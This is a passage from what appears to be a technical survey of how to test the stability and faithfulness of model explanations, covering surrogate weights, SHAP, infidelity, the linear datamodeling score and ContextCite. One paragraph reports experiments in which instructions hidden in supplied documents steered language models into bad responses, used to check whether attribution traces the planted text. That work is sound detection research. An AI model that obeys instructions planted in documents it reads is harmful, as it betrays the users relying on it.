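| GPEC | Complexity of the nearby decision boundary; sampling error if supplied | Retraining | Explanations of many inputs and a Gaussian process |
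| Frequentist intervals (Marx and colleagues) | Limited training data | Models outside the chosen class | Many training runs; very wide intervals |
| Bayesian intervals (Marx and colleagues) | Limited training data, given the prior | Errors in the prior | Sampling models from the posterior |
| Conformal intervals (Marx and colleagues) | Limited training data, on average over the prior | Errors in the prior; guarantees for the data at hand | About 100 training runs |
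| ϕ-Table (Kim and colleagues) | Choice of records to explain | Retraining; selection of features | SHAP values for the sample and one regression |

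## Why a stable explanation can be unfaithful

In the two-feature bank model, 5,000 perturbations give debt a weight of 0.40 ± 0.01, and repeated runs confirm it. Yet clearing the debt would lower this applicant's probability of refusal by 0.8, twice what the weight suggests. The interval is correct for the average effect of debt over all the perturbations, but the applicant wants to know its effect on their own application. More runs can't reveal the difference because each one estimates the same average.

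### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that the model never used. The bank's printout carries the same risk. Most people expect debt to matter in a loan decision, so a list with debt at the top looks right whether or not the model uses debt.

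People can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

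An analyst who can only query a model cannot see its reasoning, so for surrogate weights, faithfulness means matching the model's behaviour. Whether the weights match depends on how the reader interprets them. The weight of 0.40 is faithful if read as an average effect, but not if read as the effect of clearing the debt in this file. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because every explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

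### Three kinds of stability

*Run stability* is how little an explanation changes when the analyst recomputes it for the same model and input with a new random seed. Conti and colleagues' k-stability measures this for rankings.

*Input stability* is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure its opposite, which they call max-sensitivity:

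$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

Here $\Phi(f,x)$ is the attribution for model $f$ at input $x$, and $r$ is the maximum distance from $x$ to a nearby input $y$. In practice, the maximum change is estimated as the largest found in a sample of nearby inputs.

*Retraining stability* is how little the explanation changes when the developer trains the model again.

An explanation can be stable in one way but not in others. For tree-based models, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact SHAP values without random sampling, so every run gives the same numbers. But a small change in the applicant's file, or retraining the model, can still change how the features rank.

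Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests treat instability as proof of unfaithfulness. One common assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, so a faithful method must explain them identically. The duplicate debt columns are a counterexample, because the dollar model and the euro model agree on every real applicant and still need different explanations. The two models disagree only on artificial files whose columns contradict each other.

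### Bias and variance

Suppose $w^*$ is the number that would correctly answer the reader's question, and $\hat w$ is the weight from one run. The error $\hat w-w^*$ is the sum of two gaps: from $\hat w$ to its average over many runs, and from that average to $w^*$. Squaring the sum and averaging over runs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w-w^*)^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat w]-w^*\big)^2}_{\text{bias squared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w-\mathbb{E}[\hat w])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

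The product of the two gaps averages to zero because a weight's deviations from its own average cancel over many runs. The correct answer $w^*$ appears only in the bias. Repeated runs show the variance, which is how much the weights scatter around their own average, but their results would be the same whatever the value of $w^*$.

In the bank example, the applicant's $w^*$ is 0.8 and the average weight is 0.4, so the squared bias is 0.16. With 100 perturbations, the variance is 0.04², or 0.0016, and the expected squared error is 0.1616. With 5,000 perturbations, the variance falls to about 0.00003 and the expected squared error to about 0.16003. Using fifty times as many queries therefore removes 98% of the variance but only about 1% of the expected squared error.

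If an auditor wants the average effect of debt over the four combinations, $w^*$ is 0.4. There is then no bias, and the extra queries remove nearly all of the error.

The same equation applies to retraining if the averages are taken over retrained models. An error that all the models share, as in the naive intervals that Marx and colleagues tested, is then part of the bias.

### Stable but unfaithful

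A program could ignore the bank's model and print 0.31, 0.24 and −0.07 for every applicant. Its output would be perfectly stable across runs, inputs and retraining. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation like this gets the best possible score on max-sensitivity.

Conti and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own measure, k-stability. They state that a completely unfaithful method can reach the maximum score, because attributions that settle on arbitrary but distinct numbers are perfectly separable. All three of the program's numbers would count as reliably ranked. Conti and colleagues also prove that a perfectly faithful method approaches the maximum distance between neighbouring features as its randomness vanishes, provided that the true importances differ. A top score therefore can't show whether a method is faithful or unfaithful.

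A correct explanation can also score worse than the fake one. In the two-feature bank model, debt and missed payments both have an average effect of 0.4. Their weights have the same distribution however many perturbations the analyst uses, so neither feature reliably ranks above the other and $k$ stays at 1.

The XOR filter shows that an honest calculation can go wrong as well. When perturbations keep each form with probability 0.5, both weights have a limit value of zero. The surrogate then predicts 0.5 for every perturbation, and the actual output is always 0 or 1, so the misfit $\sigma$ is 0.5. With 10,000 perturbations, the standard error of each weight is

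$$\frac{2\times0.5}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}=0.01$$

The 95% interval is therefore about 0 ± 0.02, and a million perturbations would narrow it to ±0.002. An analyst could report with great confidence that neither form has a noticeable effect, although adding or removing either one always switches the alarm on or off.

These zeros have all three kinds of stability. They are the same in every run (apart from small sampling error), for each of the four possible files, and for every retrained model that learns the same rule. The only sign of a problem is the surrogate's R² of zero.

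Analysts who keep forms with probability 0.1 or 0.9 would not get that warning. Their surrogates fit well, and the weights at each setting would be stable across repeated runs, even though the signs are opposite at the two settings. Explanations also conflict in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and co-authors compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this kind of disagreement to the methods' different assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, so making each method more repeatable would not resolve it.

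### Faithful but unstable

Suppose the bank's system returns only "refuse" or "accept", chosen at random according to the model's probability. An analyst submits the applicant's file 25 times and the same file without the debt 25 times, then subtracts the second share of refusals from the first. The result is correct on average, at 0.8, but its standard error is √(0.09/25 + 0.09/25), or 0.085, so one attempt might give 0.72 and the next 0.88.

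A surrogate fitted to 5,000 of these yes/no answers would give debt a weight of 0.40 ± 0.02. It would look far more reliable than the direct comparison, which used only 50 queries, but its typical error for the applicant's question would be 0.4, nearly five times as large. The direct method is faithful on average, though a single result can still be far from the true value.

An explanation can also vary because the model uses different features for different inputs. A bank's model might use only missed payments for applicants under 25 and only debt for everyone else. Suppose an applicant has both missed payments and debt, and the model gives the same probability of refusal on the day before their 25th birthday and on the birthday. A faithful explanation would still change from missed payments to debt.

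This example breaks another assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests, namely that similar inputs with similar outputs must have similar explanations. According to Conti and colleagues, Agarwal and co-authors object that simple measures of input stability assume the model behaves similarly at nearby inputs. Agarwal and co-authors therefore also measure how much the explanation changes relative to the change in the model's output or internal representation. Comparing with the output would not help here, since the output stays the same. The analyst might detect the switch from the internal representation, but would need access to it.

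Yeh and colleagues give a better criterion, showing that if an explanation varies much more than the model does around an input, it must be unfaithful somewhere nearby. If every perturbation changes the model's output almost identically for two neighbouring files, two very different explanations can't both describe those changes well. The birthday explanation passes this test because the model's response to removing the debt changes at 25.

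In one case from their experiments on ImageNet photographs, the most faithful explanation was also the least stable. They measured *infidelity*, the average squared gap between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the actual change. The explanation they had designed to minimise infidelity scored 0.04, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the others, but it also had the highest max-sensitivity, at 1.33. Its low infidelity is unsurprising because the test used the same kind of perturbation as the design, but the result shows that lowering infidelity need not make an explanation more stable.

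### Attention in language models

*Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, provides larger-scale evidence. A surrogate in this paper is an open language model that stands in for a closed one, not a linear model fitted to outputs. The stability it measures is agreement between different models on the same prompts, which differs from the three kinds above.

Chlenski and colleagues could look inside only the five open models, where they recorded *attention*, the internal numbers that set how strongly each token draws on the others. Researchers often read attention as a measure of importance. They tested how well two open models agreed on each internal signal, and how well a signal from one model predicted the effect on another model of deleting a sentence.

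| Internal signal | Agreement between open models (median r²) | Prediction of deletion effects in open models (median r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.005 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.003 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 | 0.065 |
| Direction of the internal change | 0.201 | 0.254 |

Average attention was nearly the same in all the open models, but it explained only about half a percent of the variation in deletion effects. On six other combinations of benchmark and text unit, agreement on average attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.95, while its score for predicting deletion effects never exceeded 0.044. The least stable signal in the table is the best predictor of deletion effects, but this did not hold in the other six settings, where the size of the internal change predicted them better than its direction did.

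These figures compare one model's attention with deletion effects in another, so they do not directly test whether attention describes its own model. The two medians still limit how closely it could. If attention in models A and B has an r² of 0.904, and A's attention has an r² of 0.005 with B's deletion effects, then B's attention can have an r² of at most about 0.14 with B's deletion effects.

A bigger problem is that attention can't be negative, while deleting a sentence can move the answer either way. By the paper's definition, attention is compared with the signed effect. Attention could match the size of every effect and still have an r² near zero if positive and negative effects were balanced. The figure of 0.005 may therefore make attention look worse than it is.

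The two summaries of attention avoid this problem because their values can't be negative. Average attention takes the mean of the attention scores, while rollout traces attention through the layers and accounts for information that bypasses it. Both summaries were highly stable across models, but the r² between them was at most 0.054, so they can't both measure how important each sentence is.

The deletion effects themselves agreed much less between open models, with a median r² of 0.399. Noise explains little of this disagreement, since Chlenski and colleagues estimated from five repeated runs that noise alone would allow an r² of at least 0.913. By definition, a deletion effect correctly gives what happens when someone removes a sentence, so the models must really differ in which sentences they rely on. An explanation that looked the same for all five models would misdescribe at least some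 of them.

Some language models also explain their answers in words. Researchers test these explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the answer and the explanation stay consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only self-consistency. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model may use different internal processes to produce its answer and its explanation.

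### When stability and faithfulness improve together

Stability and faithfulness can still be related in practice. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that both tend to be better where the model is more certain. They use *epistemic uncertainty*, which arises where the training data contain too little information about an input. In a random forest, they measure it as the variance of the individual trees' predictions.

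For datasets on wine, beans and rice, they sorted the test inputs into three groups by uncertainty and drew 50 from each. They then added a little random noise to each input and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. The rankings changed least for inputs with low uncertainty, somewhat more for the middle group and much more for the most uncertain inputs.

In a second test with mixed noise levels, keeping only the least uncertain half of the inputs raised the average rank correlation between the original and noisy explanations from 0.82 to 0.94 for beans, from 0.88 to 0.97 for rice and from 0.74 to 0.78 for wine. With LIME and a neural network, the gains for beans and rice were smaller, and the correlation for wine fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

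The evidence on faithfulness is less direct. Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured the squared change in the log-odds. The change was larger for low-uncertainty inputs, and they interpret this as a sign that SHAP had found features that mattered.

This could also happen if SHAP were equally faithful everywhere. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are a simple sum of contributions, and SHAP recovers each one exactly. If the top feature contributes 3 for a clear-cut applicant and 0.3 for a borderline one, replacing it gives squared changes of 9 and 0.09. The clear-cut applicant's explanation looks a hundred times better, although both are equally exact, and the trees often agree on clear-cut applicants. A fairer test would compare, within each group, the effect of replacing the top features with the effect of replacing random ones.

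They also added columns of pure noise to the data and retrained the models. For low-uncertainty inputs, SHAP assigned less of the total attribution to the noise. This may reflect how the models behave rather than how good the explanations are. An overfitted model can use a noise column, and a faithful explanation would then give that column some weight. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this type of test because it rewards an explanation for matching what the model ought to use. The link between low uncertainty and input stability is well supported, at least for SHAP on these datasets, but the evidence for a link to faithfulness is only suggestive.

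Chlenski and colleagues found another signal that can help when an open model stands in for a closed one. They used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time in the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported its own answer, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Choosing the prompts where Qwen was most confident in its answer did not improve the hit rate. A plausible signal may therefore be a poor guide to faithfulness, and only a comparison with the explained model's behaviour can show whether it works.

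Yeh and colleagues found that one can sometimes improve both properties deliberately. *Smoothing* replaces the explanation of an input with the average of the explanations of many nearby inputs. They prove that the smoothed explanation is no more sensitive than the nearby explanations are on average. For infidelity, they derive the bound

$$\text{infidelity after smoothing}\ \le\ \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\times\text{average infidelity of the nearby explanations}$$

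$C_1$ is small if the model's response to perturbations varies little between neighbouring inputs, relative to how badly the neighbours' explanations fit the input of interest. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, and it is small if the neighbours' errors cancel. With $C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.4$, smoothing at least halves the infidelity. If $C_1$ is a quarter or more, the bound is not useful.

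They illustrate the benefit with a function of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that rises like a staircase. At any point, the output responds to a tiny increase in only one of the inputs, and the input it responds to keeps alternating. At $a=20$ and $b=11.9$, the gradient is (1, 0), so only $a$ appears to matter, and at $b=12.1$ it is (0, 1). Raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. The smoothed gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5) everywhere and correctly predicts this rise of 2, whereas the original gradient at the starting point predicts no change. For a tiny increase in $b$ from 11.9, however, the original gradient is right and the smoothed one is wrong. Smoothing helps here because the reader wants to know about larger changes.

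In the birthday example, averaging the explanations for applicants just under and just over 25 would split the weight between missed payments and debt, which is wrong for both groups. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives no guarantee here because $C_1$ equals 1 when every nearby explanation describes its own input exactly.

On images of handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Smoothing did not always improve both measures. For one gradient-based method on ImageNet, it lowered sensitivity from 1.09 to 0.41 but left infidelity at 0.15. Yeh and colleagues recommend modest smoothing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the desirable properties of explanations, warns that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness.

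Yeh and colleagues also retrained the digit classifier to resist deliberately misleading inputs, which usually makes a model's behaviour smoother. The plain gradient's sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. The model had become easier to explain with the same method. Something similar may explain the findings on uncertainty, since a simple explanation is more likely to be both stable and faithful where the model behaves simply, but making the explanation of a complicated model more stable does not simplify the model.

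### Stability as evidence

Instability is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation's faithfulness than stability is evidence for it. Suppose half of an analyst's explanations are faithful enough for their purpose, and that 90% of the faithful ones and 70% of the others are stable. A stable result then raises the chance that an explanation is faithful from 50% to only 56%, while an unstable result lowers it to 25%. These rates are invented, but the same pattern appears whenever most faithful and most unfaithful explanations are stable.

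The right response to instability depends on its kind. If the weights change between runs, a single printout is unreliable even if the method is right on average, and using more perturbations or averaging several runs will help. If they change between similar applicants, the analyst should query the model on altered copies of both files to see whether its behaviour changes too. If they change after retraining, the applicant's explanation may still be correct for the model that refused the loan, but the bank should not claim that it would hold for any equally accurate model.

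## How faithfulness is tested

To test whether an explanation is faithful, an analyst uses its weights to predict what the model will do with an altered input, runs the model on that input and compares the prediction with the output. The common tests differ in the inputs altered, the method of comparison and the criterion for success, and each can give a high score to an unfaithful explanation.

### R² on held-out perturbations

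The simplest test is whether the surrogate predicts outputs it was not fitted to. For example, the analyst queries the model on 1,000 perturbations, fits the surrogate to 800 of them and computes R² on the other 200. A negative R² means the surrogate predicts those 200 outputs less accurately than their average would. The analyst has to set the 200 aside before choosing features, kernel width or penalty, because tuning these choices to the 200 would inflate the score. If the number of queries is limited, cross-validation makes better use of them. The analyst fits five surrogates, leaving out a different fifth of the perturbations each time, and scores each surrogate on the fifth left out.

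R² on the fitted perturbations flatters small samples because least squares picks the weights that suit exactly those points, including their accidents. If the outputs were pure noise, $d$ features and $N$ perturbations would still give an average R² of

$$\frac{d}{N-1}$$

on the fitted points. With ten features and 20 perturbations, that is 0.53 for a surrogate that has learnt nothing. With 5,000 perturbations it is 0.002.

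Suppose a surrogate with 20 features would have an R² of 0.6 if fitted to unlimited perturbations. If it is fitted to 50 perturbations instead, and its misfit behaves like independent noise, its R² is about 0.76 on those 50 and about 0.3 on new ones. In the bank's two-feature model, the surrogate that perfectly fitted three of the four combinations predicts 0.9 for the fourth, where the model's output is 0.1.

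R² on held-out perturbations is not inflated in this way, but those perturbations still come from the same distribution as the fitted ones. A surrogate can therefore score well on them and still be wrong about the file it is supposed to explain, as the XOR surrogate with a keeping probability of 0.1 is. R² also depends on how much the output varies. If a model's answers range only from 0.50 to 0.52, a surrogate can be within 0.01 of every answer and still have an R² of zero. Reporting the typical error in the output's units avoids this problem. BayesLIME's error term also estimates that error.

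### The linear datamodeling score

For many purposes, a surrogate only needs to predict which alterations change the output most. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures this by rank correlation. The analyst removes random sets of features, adds up the surrogate's weights for the features that remain each time, and compares the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the model's outputs.

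Suppose an answer depends on three sentences, A, B and C, with weights 4, 2 and 1, and the analyst tries five ablations (copies of the prompt with some sentences removed).

| Sentences kept | Sum of weights | Predicted rank | Actual probability of the answer | Actual rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | 0.11 | 3 | 0 |
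| A | 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 5 | 1 |
| A and C | 5 | 5 | 0.35 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation for $m$ ablations without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{5\times24}=0.8$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of ablation $i$. A score of 1 means that the weights put every ablation in the right order, and 0 means no relation.

LDS depends only on order, so the score would be the same if every weight were a hundred times larger. In the bank's two-feature model, the weights of 0.4 score 0.82 over the four combinations, and weights of 0.8 or 0.01 would score the same. LDS therefore can't show whether clearing the debt would lower the applicant's probability of refusal by 0.4 or by 0.8.

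### ContextCite

ContextCite is the clearest case of developers testing their own linear surrogate for a language model in this way. When a language model answers a question using documents supplied by a user, ContextCite estimates which sentences in the documents led to a particular statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish these sentences from ones that merely support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the claim, but ContextCite should still find the misread sentence.

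The method keeps each sentence with probability one half, records the log-odds of the original statement, and repeats this with new random ablations. It then fits a Lasso regression to the results. Unlike LIME, it weights all ablations equally, so the surrogate describes the whole range of possible contexts rather than just those close to the full context.

As few as 32 ablations can be enough because most statements depend on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. In 95% of cases, no more than 11 sentences were relevant to a statement in a news summary, and no more than 6 to an answer from a Wikipedia article. According to a known result on sparse regression, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm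 of the total number of sentences. In their tests, the Lasso needed far fewer ablations than ordinary least squares to produce a surrogate that predicted held-out ablations accurately.

The main evaluation used up to 1,000 random examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, TyDi QA, whose contexts are whole Wikipedia articles, and news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. The explained models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four other ways of scoring a sentence:

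- the drop in the statement's log-probability when only that sentence is missing (leave-one-out);
- the attention that the model pays to it;
- the size of the gradient with respect to its words;
- its similarity in meaning to the statement.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods on both LDS and the deletion test described below. More ablations could improve its results. Attention performed nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. Experiments with Mistral-7B, and smaller ones with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, gave broadly similar results.

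ContextCite has an advantage on LDS because it fits its weights to the same kind of random ablations that the test uses. The other methods were not designed to predict what happens when half the context is missing. ContextCite's lead on the deletion test is therefore more informative than its lead on LDS.

The averages also hide large differences between individual explanations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the predictions of surrogates fitted to 256 ablations against the model's outputs for 16 random examples from each of three datasets.

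| Dataset | Average number of sentences in the dataset | Median rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 32 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| TyDi QA | 166 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 103 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

It is unclear from the captions whether the plots show the same 256 ablations used in the fit. If they do, the correlations are somewhat too high.

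An explanation can get a very high LDS by capturing the effects of only one or two sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about Antarctic weather from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite gave two of them weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next 3.06. The outputs fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two main sentences. Removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, which is good evidence that the response to those two was nearly linear. But an explanation that put four equal clusters in the right order and arranged the ablations within each at random would score 0.94, even though it contained no information about the other 96 sentences. With a single dominant sentence, the score would be 0.75.

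Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are removed. With ten such sentences, removing one matters only when the other nine are already removed, which happens once in 512 ablations. Each sentence's coefficient is therefore about 0.2% of their joint effect. LDS would probably not reveal the failure, since a test with 100 ablations has only a 9% chance of including one that removes all ten.

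A statement can also depend on the context through an earlier part of the response. If the model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second sentence may get no source because it follows from the first. A sentence that supports a statement gets a low weight if the model had already learned the fact in training. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours, for example when "he" in the next sentence starts to refer to someone else. Computing the explanation takes 32 extra passes through the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold out a few ablations and measure the LDS of their own explanation before they trust it.

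They also tested ContextCite on cases where the right answer was supposedly known. They hid instructions in a document that made the model give a bad response, then checked whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. It did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of a small set of computer-optimised attacks on the same model, and about 99% of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. (The main text of the paper says more than 95% in all cases, which its own table contradicts.)

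One case was wrongly counted as a failure because the supposedly known answer was incorrect. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite's explanation was right.

### Infidelity

LDS ignores the size of an effect, but *infidelity*, the measure of Yeh and colleagues, includes it:

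$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi(f,x)-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\Phi(f,x)$ is its attribution and $I$ is a random change the analyst subtracts from the input. With on/off features, $I$ has a 1 for each feature the analyst removes, so $I^\top\Phi$ is the sum of the removed features' weights. This sum is the predicted drop in the output and the inner bracket is the actual drop, so an explanation that predicts every drop exactly scores 0.

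The analyst's choice of what to remove can decide which explanation scores as more faithful. In the bank's two-feature model, the actual drop is 0.8 whether the analyst removes one problem or both.

| Weight on each feature | Infidelity when removing one feature | Infidelity when removing debt, missed payments or both, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.21 |

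Weights of 0.8 are the most useful for an applicant who plans to fix one problem, but they have the worst score in the last column. No pair of weights scores zero in that column, because the model isn't additive.

Infidelity can reveal errors that R² misses, since it measures every change from the input being explained. The XOR surrogate with a keeping probability of 0.1 has weights of +0.8, so it predicts that removing one form lowers the output by 0.8, but the output actually rises by 1. The squared gap is 3.24, compared with 0.04 for the surrogate with a keeping probability of 0.9, although both have an R² of 0.78. If removals always take away both forms, however, infidelity doesn't distinguish the two surrogates, because it is 2.56 for both.

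The infidelity score is in squared units of the output, so whether 0.04 is good depends on how much the output changes. The natural baseline is the infidelity of an explanation that gives every feature a weight of zero, which is 0.64 in the bank example.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test looks only at the features that an explanation ranks highest. The analyst removes the top $k$ and measures how far the output falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-probability of the response $R$:

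$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log p(R\mid\text{full context})-\log p(R\mid\text{context without the top }k)$$

The drop in log probability is 0.69 if removing the selected sentences halves the response's probability, and 2.30 if it cuts the probability to a tenth. No fixed value counts as success, but if two methods explain the same response, the one with the larger drop has identified the more influential sentences. The drop from removing randomly chosen sentences should serve as a control, since some prompts show a large drop whichever sentences are removed.

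For $k=1$, no method can score higher than leave-one-out on this test, because leave-one-out removes each sentence in turn and picks the one with the largest drop. For larger $k$, other methods can score higher. If two sentences both contain the answer, removing either alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out ranks them below a sentence with a trivial effect. Random ablations often remove one of the two, which reveals the effect of the other, so a surrogate fitted to these ablations gives weight to both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used $k = 1$, 3 and 5.

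The ContextCite paper also compares its estimator with KernelSHAP on this test and reports that ContextCite picked more influential sentences, especially when there were few ablations. KernelSHAP may still estimate Shapley values well. A Shapley value is a sentence's average contribution over all the orders in which sentences can be added, and the sentences with the highest averages need not be the set whose joint removal has the largest effect.

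A deletion test ignores both the weights on the features it removes and everything below the cut-off. In the bank's model, removing the top feature lowers the output by 0.8 and removing the second as well has no further effect, which could suggest that the second feature was irrelevant. Tests that score only the size of the change, such as the squared change that Mikriukov and colleagues used, also give good scores to weights with the wrong sign. The XOR surrogate with weights of +0.8 would pass because removing a form changes the output by 1, even though the change is in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

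### Intervening inside a model

Explanations can also describe a model's internal features, and an analyst with access to the model can test these explanations by changing the features directly. A *sparse autoencoder* is an additional network that represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature stands for something recognisable, such as praise or a place name.

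In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer. Using sentences from film reviews, they trained two *probes*, classifiers that predict from the features whether a review is positive. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network, 74%. They then used SHAP to assign each feature a share of the probe's output.

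The causal test increased one feature at a time at the last word of a sentence and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's next-word prediction toward "wonderful" or "awful". Across 116 features, two rank correlations compared the scores with the measured effects, one for size and one for direction.

| Score for each feature | Probe | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
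|---|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Average SHAP value | Neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weight in the probe | Linear | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The two SHAP correlations for size and the probe-weight correlation for direction are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the other three are not. So average SHAP values gave some idea only of which features mattered, and the plain weights of the linear probe gave some idea only of the direction of their effects.

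Sampling error in SHAP can't explain this for the linear probe, because its SHAP values are exact. Each one is a feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value in the sentence and its average over 100 background sentences. Averaging the SHAP values over 2,000 test sentences therefore gives the weight times the difference between the feature's test and background averages. Both sets of sentences were drawn at random from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly due to chance and its sign is close to random. As a result, the average SHAP value can have the opposite sign to the weight for about half of the features. SHAP values for single sentences avoid this averaging. In a separate test that switched active features off, their correlation with the direction of the effect was weak but positive, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

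Part of the correlation in size may come from a shared scale. Features with larger activations tend to have larger SHAP values, and Xie and Al-Moubayed also gave those features a larger push.

A more basic difficulty, which the researchers accepted deliberately, is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words. A probe can use information that GPT-2 contains but does not use. A low correlation then shows that the explanation is a poor guide to GPT-2, even if it describes the probe perfectly.

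For the neural-network probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed far more closely with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects. Methods that share assumptions can share errors, so agreement between them is poor evidence of faithfulness.

In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. They measured how often SHAP ranked a feature that the edit had changed above one that it had not. SHAP did so 79% of the time after additions but only 52% after deletions, where guessing would give 50%, even though GPT-2's preference had moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so attribution may work better for what is present in a text than for what is missing from it.

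### Several scores side by side

Every test has gaps, so reporting several seems sensible, but a score's name can suggest that it measures more than it does. In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) present gSMILE, a method related to LIME for explaining the effect of prompts. It removes or replaces words in the prompt, measures how far the new response is from the original in meaning, and fits a weighted linear surrogate to these distances. A distance can't be negative, so a word's weight describes how much the response changes but not in which direction.

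They report five properties for three language models. Four of them have a separate value for each model:

| Name of the score | What it measures | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 3.1 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Chance that a word marked in advance as critical ranks above another word | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Stability | Overlap of the top words before and after a trivial addition to the prompt | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
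| Consistency | Standard deviation of a word's weight over ten runs | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Fidelity | Weighted R² with 32 perturbations | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.697 |

The accuracy score compares the explanation with what people expect to matter, so it measures plausibility. If a model relied on an unexpected word, a correct explanation would score lower. The stability score measures input stability, and the consistency score measures run stability. Only the fidelity score compares predictions with the model's behaviour.

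The fifth score, "faithfulness", is the correlation across the three models between the accuracy score in the table and the models' published results on a general benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues report 0.994 and conclude that good attributions go with reliable models. With only three models, however, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Two of the models tie at 0.84, so the result shows only that Claude 2.1 came first on both measures. More importantly, a model can perform well and still have a bad explanation, and the calculation never compares an explanation with what the model does when a word changes.

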